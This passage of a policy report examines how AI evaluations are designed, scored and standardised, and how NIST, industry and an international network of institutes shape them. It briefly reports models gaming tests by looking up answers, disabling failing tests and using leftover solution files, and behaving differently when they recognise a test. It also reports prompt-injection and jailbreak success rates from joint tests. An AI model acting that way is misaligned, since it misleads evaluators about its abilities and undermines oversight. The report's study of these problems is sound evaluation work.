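The network also tells evaluators to record which company serves the model. Two providers can get different results from the same model if they set different limits on input length, or if one rounds the model's numbers more coarsely to save memory. Evaluators should also state whether safeguards were on. They need to repeat runs even with the model's random sampling turned off, because the provider's hardware still introduces some variation.

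Fair comparison can conflict with full elicitation. A prompt that suits one model may hold another back, so giving every model the same prompt does not guarantee an equal chance. The network's approach is to score all models the same way, but let prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. That is sensible for safety testing, provided the evaluators spend similar effort on each model. Even then, a failed attempt shows only that these evaluators did not elicit the behaviour with these methods. A rule that relies on a low score should therefore specify how much effort evaluators must make to elicit the behaviour.

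### Scoring the answers

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer or check whether code runs. For longer answers, evaluators often use another language model as a judge and give it a rubric, a list of criteria for each level of quality. The network recommends that people grade a representative sample of the same answers to check whether the judge's grades match theirs. It also warns that a preference for automatic scoring can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can easily mark instead of what they intended to measure.

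A high score can also come from cheating. Models have looked up benchmark answers online, disabled tests that their code was failing, and found solution files left in the test environment. For this reason, AI 800-2 treats internet access as a particularly consequential setting. Evaluators can block the obvious ways to cheat, then read the transcripts, which are full records of what the model did, for signs of other ways. They should also look for signs that a model has recognised that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in ordinary use.

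Errors in the answer key can also cause an agent to lose marks for overconfidence when it was confident and right. The Princeton researchers found grading mistakes in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. When they used only checked tasks, scores for predicting success and failure rose for almost every agent.

The method of combining several tries can change a result more than any of these errors. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a question on each independent try, its average score is 30%. Its chance of getting credit over five tries is 83% if one success is enough, but 16% if at least three are required. The one-success rule suits an attacker who can recognise a correct answer and keep trying, while the average is more relevant to a user who will ask once. If a report gives only "the score", readers cannot tell which method produced it.

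### What a score says about questions outside the test

A benchmark score can be used to estimate either of two quantities. Keller and colleagues call performance on the fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy*, and performance on all potential questions similar to those *generalised accuracy*. In a simple test, the average score is the best estimate of both, but the uncertainty around it depends on which one is being estimated.

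Suppose a model tries each of a benchmark's 100 questions five times and scores 0.60 on average. Each question has a true success rate, the share of tries on which the model would succeed in the long run. If the variance of these rates between questions is 0.16, the model nearly always gets some questions right and nearly always gets others wrong.

The average variance between tries at the same question follows from these figures. For one question with success rate p, it is p(1 − p). Averaged over all the questions, it is 0.60 − (0.60² + 0.16) = 0.08. The standard errors, which describe the typical size of the error in the estimate, are then:

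- Fixed set: √(0.08 / 500) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.
- Wider class: √(0.16 / 100 + 0.08 / 500) = 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points.

For the fixed set of questions, the only uncertainty comes from random variation between tries, and 500 tries average out most of it. For the wider class, uncertainty also comes from which questions ended up in the benchmark, and there are only 100 of those. An evaluator who treated the 500 answers as independent would calculate an uncertainty of 2.2 points, which is too large for the fixed set and much too small for the wider class.

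More tries therefore do little to strengthen a claim about the wider class. The next table shows this for a model with the same average and variances.

| Test design | Standard error, fixed set | Standard error, wider class |
|---|---|---|
| 25 questions, 5 tries each | 2.5 points | 8.4 points |
| 100 questions, 1 try each | 2.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 100 questions, 5 tries each | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |
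| 100 questions, 50 tries each | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 400 questions, 5 tries each | 0.6 points | 2.1 points |

The first row is roughly what remains of a 100-question benchmark after an evaluator sets aside three-quarters of it for tuning.

Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 55%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the fixed set, this interval is 57.5% to 62.5%, so the model is clearly above 55%. For the wider class, it is about 52% to 68%, so the developer can reasonably argue that the test has not shown the model to be above 55%.

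A regulator could define the limit as a score on those 100 questions. That would be precise and easy to enforce, but the public danger does not lie in those particular questions, and developers would have a reason to train against them. If the limit applies to the wider class of questions, the rule must specify how to treat inconclusive scores. Only a score below about 47% would show with the usual confidence that a model was under the limit, and only a score above about 63% would show that it was over. Statistics can determine that range, but whether to count a model within it as safe is a policy choice.

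Even 4.2 points may be too optimistic. The calculation assumes that the benchmark resembles a random sample of the wider class, but people usually write benchmark questions to be difficult, easy to mark or unlike the ones already in the set.

### A model for separating ability from difficulty

AI 800-3 also demonstrates a technique called a generalised linear mixed model, which is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. In its simplest form the equation is:

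logit P(correct) = model ability + question effect

P(correct) is the chance that a try succeeds. The logit, the logarithm of P / (1 − P), puts that chance on a scale without upper or lower limits. A logit of zero means a 50% chance. If a model has an ability of 0.5 and an easy question has an effect of +1.5, the logit is their sum, 2, which means a chance of about 88%. For a hard question with an effect of −1.5, the logit is −1, or about 27%. The analysis estimates the abilities and question effects together from the results of many models, and treats the questions as draws from a larger population.

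Keller and colleagues applied the technique to 22 models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods but had narrower confidence intervals. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, adds that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. A higher rank on a public leaderboard may therefore be weak evidence that a model would do better on new questions.

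The question effects can help check a benchmark. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the models, while the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results. Either people and models find different things difficult or some of the labels are wrong. The technique can also reveal differences that average scores don't show. One group of models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. On the table task, their results were more consistent across attempts at the same question but varied more between questions.

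The narrower intervals depend on further assumptions. The simple equation, for instance, assumes that a question that is hard for one model is hard for the others. If one developer's model has memorised part of the benchmark, those questions are easy for that model alone, and the estimate of its ability will be too high. The method offers some ways to check its assumptions, but a regulator using it would have to be able to explain those assumptions to a court. Simple averages, with intervals that reflect their uncertainty, may be better for a legal threshold, with the mixed model used to check the questions.

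### Measuring uplift with a control group

A benchmark measures what a model can do by itself. The virus question is about what a person can do with a model's help, so the evaluator also needs to know how the person would do without it. Uplift studies make this comparison, usually through randomised controlled trials like those for new medicines. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run such studies. NIST's draft on the subject is *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, in which "SI" is the new federal term for AI.

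The study by Hong and colleagues is the largest public trial of model assistance with hands-on laboratory work of this kind. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and all received four hours of training in the use of language models. The researchers then assigned them at random to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but not language models, which the researchers blocked on participants' devices and on the network. The other 77 could use the internet and language models, including leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. Random assignment matters because people differ in skill and motivation, and the more motivated participants might have chosen the models if they had picked their own group.

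Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors judged each result against a fixed criterion without knowing the participant's group. The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, which prevented them from picking the most striking comparison afterwards. They counted dropouts as not having finished. Excluding them could have biased the comparison if one group had more dropouts.

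The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with models achieved (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is weak evidence that the models were useless, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through almost every stage of the procedures, which a pass-or-fail outcome does not measure.

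The result depends heavily on what the study asks people to do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices did biology tasks at a computer, and access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one virology test the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, though on a test with long written answers, novices with and without access did about equally well. Policymakers might conclude from this study alone that models already made novices far more dangerous, or dismiss the risk if they saw only the laboratory trial.

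Part of the explanation may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing a job. But *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' conversations with the models and finds that the models often gave wrong advice, for example about which DNA fragments to use. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. The 2025 result is therefore a weak guide to today's models, and a new trial would take months of laboratory time and many volunteers.

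Uplift studies also need carefully worded pass criteria. If a rule allowed release whenever a trial found "no statistically significant uplift", a developer could pass by recruiting very few people, since a small trial rarely finds anything significant. A better rule would require the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below a stated limit, which would give developers a reason to run larger trials. Hong and colleagues' main result would meet a limit of threefold uplift but not a twofold limit.

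Several of the practitioners' problems are organisational. Paskov and colleagues describe standard task libraries and versioned testing infrastructure as emerging solutions, so that a later study can use the same tasks and change only the model. That would make later studies cheaper as well as easier to compare, because much of the work is designing a realistic task and a fair criterion for success.

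### Writing the report

AI 800-2 recommends that evaluators share details and data, and limit their claims to what the test supports. Similarly, Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes reading safety evaluations the way biologists read each other's papers, by asking what the researchers measured and then which claims that supports. For example, a test might show that a model with its safeguards off answered 60% of 100 virology questions correctly. The claim that this model can help a novice make a virus is much larger, and needs evidence of the kind an uplift study provides.

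A reporting template based on AI 800-2 and the network's guide would include at least:

- the decision that the evaluation is meant to inform, and the definition of the capability;
- the benchmark and its version, the number of questions, and any questions left out;
- the exact model version, the provider, the reasoning setting and the state of the safeguards;
- the prompts and settings that the evaluator tried and rejected;
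- the scoring rule, and how well an automated judge agreed with people;
- the number of tries, the standard error, and whether it refers to the fixed set or the wider class;
- any sign of cheating or of the model recognising the test.

AI 800-2 suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as essential for judging an agent's safety. In their study of the customer service benchmark, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the accuracy scores did not reveal. For biological and chemical tests, however, a transcript may contain the information the evaluator is trying to keep from the public. Institutes can share these transcripts with each other under confidentiality terms, but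 outside scientists then have to trust a result they cannot fully check.

### How shared software standardises practice

A template works only if people fill it in. UK AISI has taken a more direct route with Inspect, software that anyone can use to write and run evaluations. It queries the model, handles errors and records the results, and it comes with many public benchmarks. The network's guide recommends frameworks of this kind and also names Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore.

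Shared software can make practice more uniform even when no one has agreed on a document. Two laboratories that each write their own code for a benchmark will probably differ in small ways, such as how they phrase the instructions or whether they accept "B" and "(b)" as the same answer. If both use the same Inspect implementation of the benchmark, they get the same prompts and scoring rule unless they deliberately change them. Their logs also share a format, so one team can examine the other's results. Software that keeps full records automatically makes it easier for a busy team to follow a guideline that asks for them.

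Inspect gives UK AISI more influence over methods than its formal role suggests, because every laboratory that uses Inspect adopts some of UK AISI's choices. UK AISI can also correct a fault in days, whereas a committee would need months to amend a published standard.

The speed comes from leaving out the consensus procedure. The maintainers choose the defaults, and users who disagree can change their own copy but have no vote. A mistake in a popular benchmark's code spreads to everyone who runs it, and their matching results may look like confirmation. Shared software also leaves major decisions open, including how many tries to allow and what score should cause concern. Evaluators still have to record which version of the code they ran. The international network recommends a numbering scheme in which a change to the first digit signals a significant change in the test's design.

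### Perplexity and the appeal of a simple number

A dispute in late 2026 showed how hard it is to find a single measure of overall capability, the most general concern about frontier AI. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web, they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

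Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word or part of a word that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A model that gives every correct next piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better predictors have lower perplexity. A computer can calculate it quickly from any text, without judges, a rubric or volunteers. Because a long text contains many predictions, the standard error can be very small.

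Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. This can make it much better at writing software or carrying out a long plan without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Companies could therefore keep making models more capable through reinforcement learning even under a limit on perplexity.

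A developer could also easily game the measurement by training a model to predict the test passages slightly worse while keeping its useful skills. Even honest comparisons need care, because models divide text into pieces of different sizes, and shorter pieces are easier to predict. Regulators could standardize the text and the unit of measurement, but text prediction would still be only a proxy for the ability to act, which is a more basic weakness.

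Perplexity may be useful as an early warning, since a sudden improvement in prediction would be a reason to test a model more thoroughly. It is unsuitable as the basis for a binding limit because it is the wrong quantity to measure, and reducing the standard error does not fix that. The alternatives are slower and more expensive, as the laboratory trial with 153 volunteers shows, and anyone proposing a capability limit has to budget for them.

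## Bringing developers and the public into the drafting

AI institutes lack much of the evidence they need to write testing guidelines. Developers have the unreleased models and know how those models fail, security companies see attacks on their customers, and universities employ specialists in measurement. The US centre gathers this knowledge in four main ways, and outsiders can see far more of some than of others.

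| Method | Who takes part | What they give | What they get | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement | One developer and the centre | Models before release, often with weakened safeguards | Test findings and a main contact in government | The models and most results; some tests are classified |
| Consortium | Organisations that NIST has screened | Expertise, data, products or models | A part in writing early drafts | Members' own accounts of the work |
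| Workshop | People who register | Practical experience and criticism | Direct contact with the officials who draft | Small-group discussions, apart from summaries |
| Public comment | Anyone | Written evidence and proposals | A chance to influence the text | Usually nothing |

### Testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The centre has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the news site MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these provide for tests before a model's release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.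 Its public list of model assessments is much shorter, so most of the results have presumably stayed with officials and the companies.

Developers often supply versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a government group on AI and national security. The agreements allow for work in classified settings. In return, developers learn of weaknesses they can fix. They also deal mainly with one office, because the commerce secretary has made the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing.

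The agreements help standards work only indirectly. Evaluators who test the newest models learn which settings change a result, and they can include this in a guideline without naming a company. Readers of the guideline see the advice but not the test runs behind it. Officials also use the agreements to learn about international competition in AI.

### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST uses a consortium for questions of method that concern many organisations. It announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, and more than 280 organisations joined. Work began in January 2024. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs*, NIST accepted no new applicants for a time.

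On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. The consortium's aims now include innovation, adoption and the use of American AI systems. MeriTalk pointed out that the new name dropped "safety" almost a year after the institute's own name did. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST expected activities to resume fully in August.

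An organisation applies with a letter describing the expertise, products, data or models it can contribute. NIST screens applicants and chooses among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. New members then sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research with a federal laboratory. Foreign organisations may apply, but individuals cannot become members. Each member must list everyone who will contribute, even informally. First-come selection makes it harder for NIST to favour particular applicants, but it does not balance companies against other interests.

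The relaunched consortium has six task groups:

- One writes a "zero draft" on testing and evaluation, a preliminary standard that NIST will submit to private standards organisations.
- One designs templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests.
- One identifies gaps and open questions in evaluation methods.
- One develops tools for NIST's own programme on assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
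- One works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, on flaws in language models such as faulty reasoning and leaks of sensitive information.
- One, which NIST is restarting from the old consortium, shares approaches to measurement in chemical and biological security.

The zero draft matters most for standards because consortium members work on the text before any standards committee has voted on it. A committee can rewrite it, but people who start from a complete text tend to keep its structure and definitions.

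Members have little freedom to describe this work. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gives the wording they may use in public about the consortium and tells them not to go beyond it. They may repost NIST's announcements but must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. Some control is reasonable, since a company could otherwise present membership as a government endorsement. But read literally, the restriction would also stop a university scientist from reporting that a company had pushed a weak test into a draft.

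### Requests for public comment

NIST also asks the public for evidence before it has a draft. In January 2026 the centre used the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, to request information on the security of AI agents. It asked about threats, current practices, ways to assess an agent's security, limits on where agents operate, and research needs. It accepted answers until 9 March.

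More than 80 organisations and individuals sent substantive comments. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) reviews them for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. About 50 of the roughly 70 respondents it lists are companies or trade associations. A handful are university groups, and one is a state regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. Japan's national committee for SC 42 also responded, so even a body involved in international standards saw reason to influence an American guideline early. The list includes no trade union and no obvious consumer group.

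Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of creating a separate one. Amazon and Microsoft took this position, as did the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Trade associations generally asked for voluntary guidance without detailed prescriptions. Other respondents wanted shared resources. Google proposed benchmarks for agents, Lockheed Martin wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities, and Princeton researchers suggested procedures for measuring reliability.

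### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers comment under their own names, but they also have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and it describes itself as an "industry-supported non-profit". It has workstreams on biology, cyber risks, nuclear risks, AI security and developers' own safety frameworks.

The Frontier Model Forum gets specialists from its member companies to agree on a practice, publishes the result, and draws on it when officials ask for advice. When NIST circulated an outline of its zero draft on testing in 2025, the Forum based its comments on members' expertise and the consensus reached in its own technical work (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Such comments save officials time because several competing companies have already agreed on a position, but officials don't see the disagreements the companies resolved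 beforehand.

The Forum's comments on AI 800-1, the centre's draft guideline on misuse of AI models, show what it tries to change. In September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum (2024) praised the draft and made four main requests:

- to say explicitly that developers should assess *marginal risk*, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools;
- to explain what kind of outside expertise developers should seek;
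- to warn more clearly that publishing too much about evaluations can itself be dangerous;
- to distinguish a model from the complete system that users see, which often has extra safeguards.

The request on marginal risk has the largest consequences. The draft already told developers to compare a model with alternatives, including other AI models. If those alternatives include competitors' models from the previous month, each new release may add only a little risk, and a long series of small increases could pass without any one causing alarm. The Forum's own example, a search engine, is a more stable comparison. Measuring marginal risk is also sound science, and uplift studies do it by using a control group. The result depends heavily on the baseline, which a guideline can fix by specifying a date or a set of tools.

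On transparency, the draft called for enough detail to let others reproduce an evaluation. The Forum suggested publishing only some of the prompts and data, partly to keep test questions from leaking into future training data. Such leaks are a real problem, and NIST now hides the test data in its own AITE programme. But secrecy also protects a developer from critics who might find a flaw in its tests.

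Later that year, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) answered the institute's questions on chemical and biological AI models. In its March 2026 response to the request on agents, the Forum (2026) called prompt injection, the hijacking technique that NIST had studied, a "currently unsolved weakness" and asked the centre to develop repeatable ways of measuring resistance to it. In June its director, Chris Meserole, testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Few universities or charities have staff who can respond to every official request.

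### From a workshop to published practices

These contacts can lead to a document, as in NIST's work on AI incidents. Under America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, NIST was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards and best practices for incident response teams. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a public workshop in Gaithersburg, Maryland, with more than 400 participants.

Raunak, of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and Cihon, of the centre, presented an outline in the opening slides, *AI Incident Management* (2026). They divided incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. They proposed updating existing cybersecurity guidance for attacks and, for misuse and malfunction, writing new recommendations focused on national security and public safety. The outline gave participants a definite plan to criticise, but it also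 limited what they were likely to discuss.

NIST lists 15 outside speakers and panellists for the workshop. Five worked for companies: Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Google, Hugging Face and Zenity. Others came from universities, non-profit groups such as the AI Incident Database, and Japan's AI institute. In the afternoon, participants split into smaller groups, whose moderators reported back to everyone.

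Meserole spoke for the Frontier Model Forum. In his slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), he separates the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal reports to an authority after an incident. He warns against schemes in which sharing information accidentally triggers a duty to report, and against deadlines too short for proper analysis. Avoiding these problems would reduce the burden on the Forum's members. Avoiding the first would also benefit the public, because a company will share fewer early warnings if each one might start a legal process.

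On 20 October the centre published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies. Its ten voluntary practices are meant to help organisations prepare for, detect, respond to, recover from and report incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intent (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*; NSA, 2026).

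NIST announced its report on the workshop, IR 8621, only on 2 November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the report as an account of participants' views and lists future tasks. These include helping model developers prepare for incidents, improving evidence collection, settling who is responsible for what, and updating SP 800-61, the general guideline on responding to cybersecurity incidents that NIST (2025) had last revised in April 2025.

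The practices came out 13 days before the workshop report was announced. The drafters may well have used their own notes from the May workshop, since the centre helped run it and it covered a closely related subject. But no published record links any practice to a participant's advice, and the NSA did not mention the workshop or a public draft in its announcement. The agencies finished the practices just over five months after the workshop, much faster than a formal standard is usually completed. They could move that fast because they needed agreement only among themselves.

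### Evidence of capture

In the published comments on agent security, several companies recommended what they sell. Okta, which sells identity-management software, wanted NIST to treat agents as "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a domain-based naming service for agents. CrowdStrike and Elastic, which sell security products, argued that agents need controls outside the model because the model's own defences are insufficient. That advice may still be right. CSET, which has no product to sell, also cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past such defences more than 90% of the time.

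A government body can do what a company asks without having been captured by it. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST in March that existing incident definitions, including those in SP 800-61, do not fit cases where an agent causes harm using access it legitimately has. NIST's list of tasks now includes an update to SP 800-61. The companies may have influenced that choice, but Raunak and Cihon had already proposed updating the guidance for other reasons. The change would also probably give companies more to prepare for.

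AI 800-2 is a better test for capture. On releasing transcripts, its January draft is closer to the Forum's caution in 2024 than to what the Princeton researchers want. If the final version keeps this wording without explaining why, the suspicion of capture will be stronger.

Wallsten and Lam doubt that capture is currently a serious problem in agent security. The respondents work on many different parts of the technology, and no part is concentrated enough for one company's preferences to decide the framework. This argument is persuasive for the market they studied but less reassuring for tests of dangerous capabilities, where the centre relies on a handful of developers for unreleased models and those developers have a shared association to represent them. Wallsten and Lam see more danger in NIST choosing a single design. If it built its guidance around one company's method of identifying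 agents, competitors would have to adapt. Only one respondent, the App Association, raised the related concern that guidance written with very large companies in mind could shut out small developers.

The best argument for close cooperation is that only developers have the models and data needed to test unreleased systems with their safeguards removed. The argument is much weaker for statistics, scoring and reporting, which outside researchers can work on, as Princeton researchers did in their study of agents' reliability. An institute that depends on developers for access therefore doesn't have to rely on them for its methods.

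Wallsten and Lam dispute another defence, that companies remain free to ignore the documents. They reply that voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect, because courts, government buyers and insurers may start to use them as a measure of reasonable care. A company that shapes a guideline may therefore be shaping the standard a court later uses to judge it. This is a reason to argue about the wording while the document is still a draft.

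Public comments are also a safeguard because anyone can read what Microsoft asked for and compare it with the final text. But they show only one side of the exchange. An ISO committee has to respond to every comment, whereas the centre said only that responses to its request "may inform" its work. If NIST published a short table of the main requests, with its decision and reason for each, influence would be much easier to trace. Comments are also only one of the centre's four methods, and the testing agreements and consortium discussions leave far less for outsiders to examine.

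A larger change may come from the White House. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that it announced an accord with six frontier developers on 29 September 2026, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. In Abbott and Levi-Faur's model, the targets of regulation would then run their own intermediary. Companies would write the first draft, and the centre's consultations would give the public less influence than they do now.

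## Working across borders: the network of institutes and its joint tests

A developer that releases one model worldwide could face a different safety test in every country. The main attempt to avoid this is an international network of AI institutes, which has published three joint tests and one evaluation guide. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) builds on a statement of intent from the Seoul AI summit that May.

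### Coordination and the new name

Shortly before the founding meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) described the network in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* as a gathering of separate bodies, with no formal rules on who could join or how it would make decisions. They proposed three tiers of membership and a secretariat with some permanent seats, probably for the UK and the US. The network has since developed a lighter structure, in which members meet alongside AI research conferences and summits and one member acts as coordinator, currently the UK (2026).

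In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade press noticed that the new name omits "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their own names.

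The new name describes the network's work fairly well, since its joint tests had focused on methods from the start. It also signals a narrower aim. In 2024 Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested that members first seek agreement on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say what they will do as their models become more capable. The network's first guide instead covers how to run automated benchmarks, but not how to interpret the results. Members have therefore agreed on some aspects of measuring a model but have not agreed on which results should delay its release.

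### Agreed practices and open questions

In February 2026 the network published eight areas of consensus and five open questions, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced them in the US. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, make the main findings understandable to non-specialists, and consider how models perform in different languages and cultures. The other five areas repeat familiar advice on benchmarks, that evaluators should set an objective first, report methods so others can repeat the work, match the settings to the purpose, check quality throughout, and produce valid results with estimates of uncertainty.

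Few evaluators would object to any of these. The open questions are more useful to someone drafting a standard, because they show where a committee would probably get stuck. Members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing measured could lead to harm. They also had not decided what to do first with limited resources, what to keep confidential, and how to test a complete AI system as well as the model inside it. They favoured report templates but could not agree on how flexible these should be. Readers may be unable to compare two reports without a fairly rigid template, but a single form would be a poor fit for both a multiple-choice test and a month-long study of an agent.

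Three members published answers in time for the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France advised evaluators with few resources to start from the decision a test will inform, and to run light tests before expensive ones. Canada argued for as much transparency as possible, except for details such as dangerous datasets and successful methods of breaking safeguards. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems in realistic environments. These papers give the views of individual institutes. The network's *Best Practice*, completed at the same time, still treats how to set priorities with limited resources as an open question.

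### The three joint tests

Members have also tested models together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in each joint exercise and found none published after the July 2025 exercise. The table leaves out a smaller cybersecurity strand that the UK led in February 2025.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
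| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
| Multilingual safety, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia ran their own tests in one language each |
| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Two unnamed models, one closed and one open | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations |
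| Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking tasks, ten attempts at each | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |

In the pilot, the US institute found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The second exercise tested whether safeguards also weaken outside English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human annotators judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, though all stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. Safeguards against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules, were the weakest. On privacy, however, English did worse than others, trailing the best language by about 14% for one model.

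The third exercise gave models tasks to carry out with tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, some were harmless but exposed the agent to hidden malicious instructions, and others were ambiguous, such as sending a message when two contacts share a name. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report average pass rates of about 46% for one of the two agents and 23% for the other. These rates are much lower than those in the conversational test, although the two exercises used different models and tasks.

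An unsafe model can still have a low rate of harm if it lacks the skill to finish harmful tasks. Canada's institute found that agents tested in Farsi often started a harmful task but completed only part of it, apparently because they struggled with the translated tools. The institute therefore expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

### How results came to differ

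Singapore repeated the multilingual test three times in English and twice in Japanese, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run everywhere else. Japan and Australia ran their own tests to see whether the software and hardware that serve the model (the inference environment) changed the results.

Japan reported that 63.7% of prompt-injection attacks in Japanese succeeded against one model, compared with 26.3% in English. In the exercise's main results, around 50% of responses to such attacks in Japanese were acceptable for at least one model. Japan's run differed from the main exercise in both its inference environment and its scoring, which was automatic rather than based on human judgement, so the gap between the two Japanese results cannot be attributed to the environment alone.

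Institutes can report different figures from the same results. In the report on agents, Canada's chapter gives the closed model's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while France's gives 60%. The two institutes may have treated unclassifiable cases differently, which would be enough to produce such a gap. A standard could prevent this by specifying which cases to exclude from the calculation.

Translation changed some prompts. In a Malay prompt, a translator turned the English word "Hello" into "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" was not an English word. Another prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds innocent. Canada's institute used Hong Kong Cantonese for its prompts but judged the answers by Canadian law, under which some requests meant to be malicious were no longer clearly so.

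People also disagreed about identical or equivalent answers. A French annotator thought one response was detailed enough to help a wrongdoer, while the English annotator did not. Four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

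The automated judges were a larger problem. In the multilingual test, the judge disagreed with human annotators in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu cases. With agents, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the judge and the language. An overall rate of agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. Japan published a breakdown of 400 responses from each model:

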